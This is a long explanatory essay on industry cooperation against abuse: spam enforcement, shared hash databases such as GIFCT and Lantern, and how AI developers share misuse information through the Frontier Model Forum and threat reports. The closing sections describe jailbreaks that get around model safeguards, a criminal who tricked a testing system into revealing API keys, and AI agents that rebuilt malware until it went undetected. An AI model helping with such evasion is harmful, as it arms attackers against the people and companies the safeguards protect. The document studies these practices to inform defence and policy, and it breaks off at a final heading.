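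The share of software sellers that stopped was about twice as high, although this was only six cases out of 16. Some orders may also have failed because the seller had spotted the researchers. The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. In November 2011, one program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software), and a week later that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it covered every software program and pursued each new account as it appeared. The complaints against drug sellers were less thorough.

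The surviving sellers adapted. Two affiliate programs that sold software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, since only the brand's owner could complain about them. Drug sellers began disguising their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Some asked new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, but this drove away real buyers too, and one affiliate said that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. McCoy (2016) said in a talk that payment processors for counterfeit goods were by then sharing blacklists to screen out test purchases, much as defenders share blocklists to stop spam.

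### The American and Dutch laws

In 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets a company send unsolicited advertising until the recipient objects. It bans deceptive subject lines and some methods of collecting addresses, and requires each message to include a postal address and a way to opt out. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Rebecca Coyne describes how the act displaced stronger state rules. Thirty-six states already had spam laws. Twenty-six of them let recipients sue, and California and Delaware required senders to get consent first. CAN-SPAM overrode state rules on commercial email except those against deception. It left enforcement mainly to the FTC and internet providers, gave the FTC no extra money or staff, and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

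MX Logic, which sold email filtering, reported that 97 percent of spam broke the new law in 2004. In December 2005 the FTC told Congress that spam had begun to decline, but it admitted that better filters might have done more than the law to reduce it (Mark, 2005, *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*).

The Dutch law, in force since May 19, 2004, required senders to be able to prove that recipients had consented. It made an exception for businesses writing to their own customers about similar products, and at first it protected only individuals, not companies. The telecommunications regulator, OPTA, opened a complaints website the day the law took effect. OPTA's *First year's fight against spam yields positive results* reported 7,114 complaints, 47 investigations, 21 warnings and four fines.

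The best-known claim about the law is that it cut Dutch spam by 85 percent. The European Commission's *Fighting spam, spyware and malicious software* (2006) credited this to five full-time staff and €570,000 of equipment. In *Spam legislation in the Netherlands*, de Natris (2013) drew on his experience as an OPTA enforcement officer and wrote that the 85 percent covered only "identifiable Dutch language spam", which had gone within six months, and that the law did nothing about international spammers. If 5 percent of a Dutch user's spam was in Dutch, for example, an 85 percent cut would have removed only about 4 percent of the total. Neither source explains how the drop was measured. The Internet Society later dated the drop to 2010, four years after the Commission had cited it.

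De Natris also says that OPTA issued its first fines after six months. If so, most of the drop came before OPTA had fined anyone. The most likely explanation is that many Dutch-language spammers were ordinary local businesses, which stopped once spamming was clearly illegal and customers had somewhere to report it. Professional spammers had less to fear, since OPTA's largest spam fine at the time was €75,000, for a man who had sent at least nine billion messages. That is about €8 per million messages, far below the roughly $80 per million that botnet operators charged for delivery. Courts also rejected three of OPTA's major cases.

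The Dutch result took more than strict wording. A 2002 EU directive required consent across the union, but according to an EU report cited in Associated Press' *EU: Spam up to 80 Percent of All E-Mail* (2006), only the Netherlands and Finland were making progress in enforcing it. Finland had imposed filtering, which the Commission said cut spam from 80 percent to about 30 percent of email. Some other member states had opened no investigations.

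### Was American inaction a choice?

Coyne argues that a stronger law was possible. She says politicians and industry promoted the idea that nobody could govern the internet, which made a weak law look like the only realistic one. The Direct Marketing Association warned that strict rules could "strangle electronic commerce at birth", and CAN-SPAM's supporters said that a patchwork of state laws made no sense for a medium without borders. Coyne points out that Congress had banned unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991 and that courts had upheld the ban, partly because such faxes shift the advertiser's costs onto the recipient, as spam does.

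Coyne hears the same argument in current American debates over AI. In Executive Order 14365, President Trump attacks a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and ties federal broadband grants to the repeal of state AI laws that the government considers too onerous. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have also warned of a patchwork. She fears that people will accept harm from AI, as they accepted spam, because they believe nobody could have prevented it.

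One objection is that spammers would have moved abroad. AOL reported a 10 percent rise in spam from overseas in 2004, and in 2006 two-thirds of the spam that Europeans received came from outside the EU. De Natris, who thought the Dutch law had worked, still called territorial limits a major problem. This is a strong objection to relying on one country's law, but a weaker defense of American policy, because McColo's servers, which were behind much of the world's spam, were in California. They were within easy reach of American courts, yet stayed online until a newspaper intervened. Spammers living abroad could also still depend on American customers and card networks.

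Coyne has less evidence that stricter rules would have worked. If 97 percent of spam broke even a lenient law, its senders would presumably have ignored a stricter one too. A consent rule would have stopped some law-abiding marketers and made violations easier to prove, but the FTC would still have needed people to find the remaining spammers. Her case is stronger on enforcement, where Congress gave the FTC a new task without funding it. She doesn't claim that the states would have ended spam if Congress had left them alone.

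### Is spam tolerable now?

The other reply is that filters made the problem small enough to live with. Most users of large mail services would probably agree, since they see little of the spam sent to them. Coyne cites an estimate of 160 billion spam messages a day, nearly half of all email. In 2008 Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 120 billion. These estimates come from different sources, so they can't establish a precise trend, but they give no sign that spammers have given up. Mail companies still have to receive or refuse all of this spam.

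The number of messages is also a poor guide to the damage. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024. About $2.8 billion of that came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates an executive or supplier, or takes over a real account, to redirect a payment. Such a fraud may need only a few carefully written messages, a tiny share of the billions sent. Email abuse can therefore be mostly tolerable in the average inbox and still do serious harm to a company that pays a false invoice.

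Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, estimated that AI had generated 51 percent of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025, but only 14 percent of business email compromise messages. The estimates are approximate because they depend on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text. They don't show that AI increased the amount of spam or persuaded more people to respond. Storm's software already varied the wording of each message automatically in 2008, so AI may mostly replace an older tool in mass advertising. It could matter more in targeted fraud, where a convincing message used to take a person some time to write.

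### What companies could do on their own

Disconnecting McColo required only persuasion, because its two suppliers could drop a customer under their own policies. Researchers and a journalist gave them a reason to do it. Companies could repeat this whenever a host depended on a reputable network, but they couldn't arrest the people behind the botnets or stop them from renting servers elsewhere. Spamhaus assumed the disconnection had also disrupted police investigations of McColo's customers.

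The payment campaign needed help from outside the mail companies, which had no power over banks in Azerbaijan or Latvia. Visa and Mastercard had that power, because a bank cut off from their networks could no longer offer its merchants card payments. Brand owners supplied the evidence and could complain under trademark law. Closures didn't need a judge's approval, but the system relied on two dominant firms and on legal rights that most victims of spam don't have.

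When no supplier or bank would act against a spammer, only the state could punish him. The Dutch regulator OPTA could demand information from anyone, enter business premises and impose fines, but it had little power outside the Netherlands. Legal force also couldn't make up for a badly chosen target. The court order against 3FN reduced spam for less than a month, while the voluntary disconnection of McColo had reduced it for four months.

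## Shared fingerprints and account signals among social platforms

Social platforms know which account posted a video, but blocking that account doesn't stop anyone who saved a copy from posting it again from a new account or on another site. In late 2016, several large platforms announced a shared database for recognizing terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded in 2017 with four members, now runs it. Since 2023, companies have also used a program called Lantern to warn one another about accounts, links and files connected with child sexual abuse.

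### How a hash works

Companies exchange hashes, short fingerprints computed from files, so that they can recognize copies without sharing the files themselves. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel does, so anyone could defeat it by re-saving a picture. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks the same. Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed one, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find copies of child sexual abuse images. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020).

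A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares. Each square brighter than the average becomes a 1 and each darker square a 0, which gives 64 digits. A compressed or slightly cropped copy may differ from the original in a few digits. The platform counts the differences and reports a match if there are, say, 10 or fewer.

Lowering that limit reduces false matches but misses more edited copies. If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, two pictures would differ in 10 or fewer digits about once in 100 million pairs. But a platform that compared every upload with 408,000 listed items would still get about 4,000 false matches per million uploads. Lowering the limit to 5 would cut this to about one false match in five million uploads. Practical systems use longer hashes, which make chance matches much rarer, though real pictures aren't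 random and some resemble each other.

### The terrorism database

The platforms were reluctant at first. Douek recounts that in 2016 executives worried that nobody agreed on what counts as terrorist speech, and one predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of a central database. European legislators had demanded action after the attacks in Paris and Brussels and threatened a law if the companies did not act voluntarily. The companies changed their minds by the end of the year.

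GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members share hashes. A member that finds terrorist material on its service computes the hash and adds it to the database if the material meets GIFCT's criteria. Other members hash new uploads and compare them with the database. If an upload matches, a reviewer checks it and the company then applies its own rules, so adding a hash doesn't by itself remove anything from another member's service. GIFCT lets each company decide how to use the database, so human review may be more thorough at some companies than at others.

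At first members could list only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added recordings by people who filmed their own attacks, and after a 2021 review it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. Members can now also list material by what it does. About 92 percent of the hashes have such a behavioral label, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, a much looser category than recordings of a particular attack or material from a named group.

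When an attacker films the violence, GIFCT's board can authorize members to add copies of the footage under a special label. Footage of a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes, and footage of the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, for 90,772. Most of these entries probably exist because people constantly re-edit such videos. At the end of 2025, the database had about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and about 200 texts.

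GIFCT reported adding about 123,500 hashes during 2025, but GIFCT (2025) had already reported 408,000 distinct items for the year before. Either nearly all the new hashes were variants of items already listed, or GIFCT did not update its count of distinct items.

Membership grew from the four founders to 39 companies at the end of 2025, and GIFCT (2026) counted 44 in November 2026. X, which was a founder under its old name, Twitter, left in 2025. Members don't necessarily use the database. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that had connected to it or were connecting, and several of these share an owner, such as Facebook and Instagram.

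GIFCT reveals very little about errors. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2 percent of the hashes had any feedback by the end of 2025, and the "vast majority" of that feedback agreed with the listing. Members can also withdraw their own entries, for instance after a colleague at another company objects or when the meaning of an image changes. GIFCT doesn't report how many entries they withdrew, how many uploads matched, how many matches were wrong or how many users appealed. It spent $215,588 on the database and its response to attacks combined in 2025, or about nine cents per hash, so members have to do most of the checking.

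### Lantern

Lantern belongs to the Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety. Its participants share what they call signals, which are pieces of information that may help another company find abuse on its own service. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled by the end of that year. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025:

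| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI systems | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

Account information makes up less than 1 percent of the total, but it can lead to people whom a list of files would miss. In one case, Meta received a police request about a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material, and used Lantern to share what it found. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used this information to identify 18 linked accounts, which it closed and reported. Payment records seldom show what a payment is for, so Block would have had trouble recognizing these accounts on its own. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts, and the police later told Meta that its information had contributed to several arrests.

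A false account signal can also do more damage than a false hash, because it links a person to child abuse. Before uploading a signal to Lantern, a company must confirm by manual review that somebody broke its child safety rules. The recipient must then investigate and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. In 2025 the Tech Coalition added precautions for cases where the suspected offender is a minor. The uploading company must verify that sharing is necessary, and the Tech Coalition helps it restrict the signal to the one company concerned.

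The results fell sharply in 2025, even though the number of companies that met the program's standard for active participation rose from 12 to 23. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and the figures for both years exclude action by the company that first shared the signal.

| Companies took action against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | about 31,500 |
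| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The Tech Coalition attributes year-to-year changes to the way companies process signals and record outcomes, and calls its totals a minimum because reporting is voluntary. These factors may explain part of the drop, but the Coalition also acknowledges that companies shared less account information than before and that some signals concerned old activity, which recipients had already dealt with. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of the program's value.

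Participants removed 44,210 signals in 2025. Some had reached the end of their permitted storage period, and others may have broken the rules for sharing. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each deleted signal and the date, so it can't tell how many were mistakes.

### New images and AI developers

A hash match means that a file closely resembles one that somebody has already examined. A photograph may still match its original after light alteration, but not after heavy alteration. A new image has no match on the list, even if its content would be obvious to a person. This was a problem before image generators existed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization whose staff grade abuse images by eye and supply a hash list, assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025. The IWF's *All-time hash data* counts 317,101 of them, or 62 percent, as new. Image generators make the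 problem worse because an abuser can produce a different image for every recipient.

Companies look for new material with classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to estimate whether a file belongs to a category. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* lists classifiers and hashing among the safeguards that its 60 member companies are increasingly adopting. A classifier can recognize an image that nobody has seen before, but it can also misjudge innocent ones. As with mail senders, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. The two methods work best together because once a reviewer confirms a classifier's finding, the company can share the file's hash so that other companies can recognize later copies.

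Platforms can also share information about the source of abuse material. Lantern participants exchanged 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses, and the most common led to services that make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Blocking links to such a service works regardless of which pictures it produces, at least until it moves to a new address.

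Social media companies supplied all 5,641. The Tech Coalition said that in 2026 it would try to get more signals from companies that offer AI products, and it planned a working group for them. Meta and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, take part in Lantern, but its published cases involve their social networks and gaming accounts. Adobe, which sells image generators, had enrolled but did not yet contribute regularly.

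Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT doesn't name it among the companies that use or connect to the hash database, and doesn't report any hashes or other data from Anthropic. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already involved through the platforms they own. A chatbot developer could check the images its users upload against the database. But it has little to hash in written answers, because they differ each time, and what it knows about a user's requests doesn't fit into a list of files.

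In 2025, a group of investigators from GIFCT's member companies similarly decided that hashes weren't enough to follow extremists who move between services, and helped draw up a nondisclosure agreement for sharing other kinds of information. The agreement could make GIFCT more like Lantern and more useful to AI developers, but it would also mean sharing more information about people, not just files.

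### Content cartels

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate oversight. She accepts that cooperation can be useful, and considers child abuse images the clearest case because the harm is extreme and nearly everyone agrees on the definition. She worries that companies copy the model into areas where people reasonably disagree. Terrorist footage can be propaganda when a supporter posts it and evidence when a journalist or human rights group does, but the file has the same hash in both cases.

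Suppose a reporter posts a clip of an atrocity, and one platform mistakes it for propaganda and adds its hash to a shared list. Twenty other platforms find a match. The larger ones may look at the context, but a company with five employees probably doesn't have the staff to do so and will trust a list compiled by companies with far more expertise. Each platform tells the reporter that she broke its rules. She doesn't know that a shared list exists or who put her clip on it. If she appeals to one platform and wins, the entry remains on the list and the clip stays down elsewhere. By contrast, a sender on a Spamhaus list usually gets an error message that includes the list's name, and so knows whom to ask for removal.

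Each company involved can also shift responsibility to another. The platform that added the hash removed nothing from the other services, and those services relied on its judgment. As with a copied blocklist entry, the 21 removals look like agreement even if only one company examined the clip. The largest companies find the most material, so in practice they set the limits of permitted speech for the smallest. Douek's remedy includes independent audits and a central appeal, so that a successful challenge on one platform would correct the shared list.

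Some of this has happened with other lists. In 2008 the IWF listed an album cover by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the country could no longer edit any page on the site. But some of Douek's other examples did not involve a shared list. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos from an archive of human rights abuses in Syria, and a French police unit wrongly demanded that the Internet Archive remove hundreds of pages, including recordings by the Grateful Dead. Douek doesn't document a case in which GIFCT's database led several platforms to remove a legitimate item, though she would reply that outsiders have no way to find one.

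She also gives an example in the programs' favor, which suggests that a small company without a shared list may resort to a cruder filter of its own. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that Islamic State supporters had adopted, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT let him remove known propaganda and leave the rest.

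### Do members really decide for themselves?

Both programs reply that a shared entry is only a lead and that each company makes its own decision. Some evidence supports this for Lantern. To join, companies must show that they have staff for manual investigations. At the end of 2025, 22 participants looked up signals through a web page and only five had connected their own software, so large-scale automatic removal is unlikely at most of them. Companies also reported only about 77,000 actions in a year with nearly a million signals. This isn't a rejection rate, because one signal can lead to several actions and many signals were out of date, but it doesn't suggest that recipients remove whatever other companies flag.

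GIFCT has published nothing comparable. The most useful figure would be the share of matches that members reviewed and decided to leave up. If that share were substantial, Douek's description of companies copying one another would be wrong. The low rate of feedback doesn't show whether Douek is right, because members would leave few comments either if the entries were accurate or if nobody checked them.

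The programs also cite outside reviews. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, assessed Lantern's human rights risks before its launch and later reviewed its extension to banks and to AI-generated material. Lantern's rules bar governments from adding signals directly, and BSR notes that participants must disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access. These are sensible protections against the pressure executives feared in 2016. But BSR also warned that laws might push companies to act on every signal, or to do so automatically. The promise that companies decide independently would then mean little, even if Lantern's rules stayed the same.

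GIFCT commissioned its own human rights assessment in 2021 and requires members to accept appeals from their users. It also worked with START, an American terrorism research consortium, on making the database more accurate and transparent. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out the recommendations during 2025. The figures on labels and feedback in its report for that year are a real improvement on its first transparency report, which, according to Douek, ran to 1,500 words and disclosed little. Outside experts still only advise GIFCT. According to its *Governance* page, the board consists of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and up to two companies that the other members elect.

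Assessing a program's design can't show how many of its entries are wrong, and neither program's 2025 report includes an independent check of a sample of entries. Lantern requires an annual compliance review, which 30 of its 31 participants completed, but that review covers the companies' conduct, not the accuracy of the entries. Douek's complaint about accountability is therefore well supported, especially for GIFCT. Her prediction that mistakes will spread is plausible, but nobody outside the programs can say how often this happens.

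An audit of the terrorism database could be small. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen items and found 20 that did not belong there, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 percent, or roughly 4,000 to 12,000 of the 408,000 items. But reviewers need to see the original files, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, and members delete those files when their storage periods expire. GIFCT allows members to withdraw a hash once they no longer have the file behind it, but doesn't report how many hashes without files remain.

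## What AI developers tell one another about misuse

AI developers mainly exchange descriptions of attackers and of techniques for getting around safeguards, along with occasional tips about a particular operation. They share this kind of information because chatbot misuse seldom leaves behind a file that another company could match by its hash. Some of it passes through a confidential agreement among six companies, some through public reports, and some through direct contacts that outsiders rarely hear about.

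### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a nonprofit for developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated March 28, 2025, reports that all six companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

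The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. Threats are attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it, and members may also share data about the people responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

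The Forum limits the exchange to risks to national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. That probably leaves out most ordinary crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency and target young men in Indonesia. A warning about the network doesn't seem to fit any of the three categories, because the scammers weren't building a weapon or trying to break into a model. OpenAI would have to send it some other way.

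The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out the scope and legal protections for information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of the information members receive, all limited to safety and security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing security holes.

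These limits matter because a safety warning can also give a competitor useful commercial information. Suppose one developer tells another that its unreleased model can break into a company's network unaided. The second developer now knows to test its own models for the same ability, but it has also learned how advanced its rival's next product is. The agreement lets it use the warning for testing but not to plan a competing launch. This restriction is hard to enforce because the people who read the warning can't forget it. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it doesn't explain how they work.

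The Forum's description contains no duty to act on a warning, so each company still decides for itself whether to close an account. This reduces the risk of a group boycott.

### What the Forum has reported

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a scientist or security engineer might ask for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, set up more channels with governments, and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

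The update doesn't give the number of warnings, the time members took to respond or any estimate of the abuse they prevented. Three months later, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example. Lantern's reports have many gaps, but they at least give the number of signals that companies shared and accounts they closed. The Forum could publish similar figures without helping attackers, such as how many of the jailbreaks that members received also worked on their own models, and how many days members took to fix them.

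In November 2025, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use "unclear". The February update only partly clarified them.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, defended a selective approach in testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) urges companies and officials to focus on "signal rather than volume" so that important warnings don't get lost among technical details. This is a good reason not to judge the program by the number of messages, but it doesn't explain why the Forum has published so little about what those messages achieved.

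He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government. More than a year after signing, the companies still seemed unsure how much they could share. The Forum's May paper gives the same reason for caution, and adds that companies will share less if they fear a penalty or a loss to competitors.

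Meserole testified that all six members were party to the agreement. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list showed no new member since Amazon and Meta, and no announcement that an outside company had begun to take part. That leaves out the developer of Grok, France's Mistral and all the Chinese developers. Any network manager could consult the first spam blocklist, but a small company that builds a service on somebody else's model can't join the Forum, because its *Membership* criteria require the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

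A closed group can keep a jailbreak secret until its members have fixed it. It could also shut out companies that contribute nothing, but the Forum calls the sharing voluntary and doesn't describe a minimum contribution.

### Public threat reports

Developers also publish accounts of abuse they have found. OpenAI began doing so in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025). Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum had alerted researchers at other member companies to OpenAI's findings and to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

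Google and Microsoft publish similar reports through their security teams, which see attacks on customers' computers as well as misuse of AI. Meserole cites a Google report from November 2025 on the first known malware to use AI models to write malicious code while running. In July 2026, Microsoft described attackers who redirected hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic and tried to infect their devices. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same method in its account of a Russian espionage group that had used Claude to build and run its tools, so Anthropic and Microsoft together had seen both the preparation and the attack.

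### A tip from OpenAI about Kenya

Anthropic's report also contains a rare example of one AI developer acting on a tip from another. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, presumably meaning that someone it had banned had come back. Anthropic looked for related activity on its own service and found one person using Claude to produce political posts for Kenyan social media.

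The user asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user also used the same template to advertise retail brands.

Anthropic removed the account and the organization behind it, and set up automatic detection of the same pattern. It doesn't say when the tip arrived, what data it contained, how long the investigation took or whether OpenAI used the Forum. Direct contact seems more likely, because political posts fit the Forum's categories poorly. Anthropic also doesn't mention passing anything on in its account of this case, although elsewhere in the report it suggests that it shared indicators in all of its influence cases.

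The tip helped Anthropic find an account it might otherwise have missed, but probably prevented little harm. Anthropic placed the operation in the lowest of six categories for reach, because the posts had not spread beyond a group of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

Tips from rivals also seem to be uncommon. Anthropic describes nine influence operations in the report. It attributes the discovery of seven to its own detection systems or investigations, one to a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and one to OpenAI. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the true share of discoveries that come from rivals could be higher or lower.

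### An OpenAI case with no reported tip

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to users in China. Users in one group asked in Chinese for short English comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and one of them called his or her social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

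OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, without saying how many there were, and traced their output to a network of apparently fake accounts on X. Some accounts in the network had also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. X appears to have suspended a number of the network's accounts without help from OpenAI. Few people had engaged with most of the posts.

OpenAI doesn't mention sharing indicators with another AI developer, although it may have done so privately. None of the posts about the supposed leak seemed to contain text from ChatGPT, so either people wrote them or another model did. If another model wrote them, its developer would have had the prompts and account details. OpenAI had noted in February, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that attackers sometimes use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

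### Why there is no lookup for banned users

A mail server can check every connecting machine against a blocklist, but an AI developer has no comparable list to check when a new customer signs up. Neither the Forum's public descriptions nor the reports by Anthropic and OpenAI mention a shared list of banned users.

Such a list would need a reliable way to identify people. A machine that sends email has to reveal a working network address, but an AI customer supplies an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and can replace all three. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Iranian propagandists, who cannot legally open Claude accounts from their own country, signed up with foreign phone numbers and hid their location.

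Some attackers use other people's accounts by stealing their API keys, the secret codes that connect a customer's software to a model and let the developer bill the customer for its use. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who used stolen keys for a month in a campaign against European political parties. He switched between the keys so that his requests blended in with those of the real owners. If a developer had put those account holders on a shared list, it would have listed the hacker's victims. Spam blocklists also block the wrong customer when an infected computer's address passes to someone else.

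### How fast a warning travels

The two developers seldom say in their case studies when they warned another company, so outsiders can't calculate a typical delay. But one case shows how little time there may be. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its API keys for several providers. The criminal then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, so a warning that needed a week of legal review would have arrived after the attacks.

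Public reports are much slower. Anthropic's latest, released on September 10, 2026, covers operations the company had disrupted since the previous December, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A developer that relied on the report alone could have learned of the earliest cases more than eight months late.

Only some information stays useful for that long. When a security product detected one of the Russian espionage group's malware programs, AI agents automatically changed and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. A hash of the old version would then have been useless, but a description of this routine would still help another developer recognize it. This may be one reason the companies publish so much about methods.

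### Who can check a warning

A developer that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day. If the model gives the forbidden answer, the warning is correct, whatever the sender's motives. The developer can also fix the problem without accusing anyone. Jailbreaks are therefore well suited to sharing between rivals, and they are among the few things the Forum says its members have exchanged.

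A developer can check a warning about a user only if that person has already used its own service, as in the Kenyan case. Otherwise it has to trust its competitor or wait.

Outsiders can sometimes check the public part of a case. Anthropic published domain names and social media accounts from several operations. Its findings about one surveillance company matched those of journalists who had obtained the company's brochure in 2023. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm which prompts a user typed or whether Anthropic closed the right account.

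### Wrongful suspensions

Published cases are weak evidence of how often developers ban innocent customers, because companies choose cases they are confident about. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the analysis probably leaves out mistaken bans based on thin evidence.

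If 2 percent of the 832 bans were mistakes, about 17 customers would have lost access to Claude. They could have gone to a competitor, but if all six Forum members had copied the bans, those customers would have lost access to the leading American models at once.

Security researchers face the greatest risk because they ask for the same things as attackers. They look for weaknesses in software, write programs that exploit them and test whether they can get past a login page. The same person can also be both. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims through bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. A developer that sees a bug bounty hunter probing a company's systems can't always tell whether it is dealing with a researcher or an attacker.

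OpenAI's Daybreak program verifies defenders in advance and then gives them fewer restrictions. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, from August 2026, reports how OpenAI's models handled advanced security requests, such as getting around a login check. A special model for users with the program's "Red" access completed 95 percent of the requests, while the ordinary model completed 1.5 percent. A researcher who lost Red access by mistake would therefore lose almost all of this help.

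A help page that OpenAI updated the same month covers problems with verification, access and unexpected safety messages. It tells customers to check that they are using the approved organization and project, and then to contact support. Support staff can correct a mistake at OpenAI but can't recall a warning that another company has already acted on. The Forum's public descriptions don't mention an appeal for the people concerned or a way to withdraw a false report.

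### What companies can share without exposing customers

The conversation itself is usually the best evidence of misuse, but sharing it can expose other people besides the customer who wrote it. For example, a user's prompts can include a victim's stolen records, and passing on the full text would spread them further.

The law also treats conversations and account details differently. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents, with exceptions that include protecting their own rights and property. It gives them more freedom to share account records with other private companies. How the act applies to chatbot conversations is less clear. European data protection law accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but only as far as necessary, and it has stricter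 rules for data about criminal offenses. A developer with customers in both places therefore can't simply send its rivals names and prompts on a regular basis.

Developers could compare hashes of email addresses instead of the addresses themselves. Each would then learn only whether one of its customers was on a rival's list. Hashing protects the addresses weakly, since anyone with a large collection of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. An attacker can also avoid a match by opening a new mailbox.

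Describing a pattern is often safer. The Bangladeshi operator's software asked for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Another developer could search its own records for requests in that form without learning anybody's name. The pattern has to be unusual, though. A search for batches of 50 tweets, as in the Kenyan case, would presumably turn up many ordinary marketing agencies.

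Public reports can expose people too. Anthropic's report on a Chinese hacking group doesn't name two students Anthropic identified as members, but it gives their field and the province where they study. For one of them, it also names a former employer and a company where the student was applying for a job. Classmates could probably work out who that student was. If Anthropic had the wrong person, a correction would be unlikely to reach everyone who had read the report.

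### How experts rank information sharing

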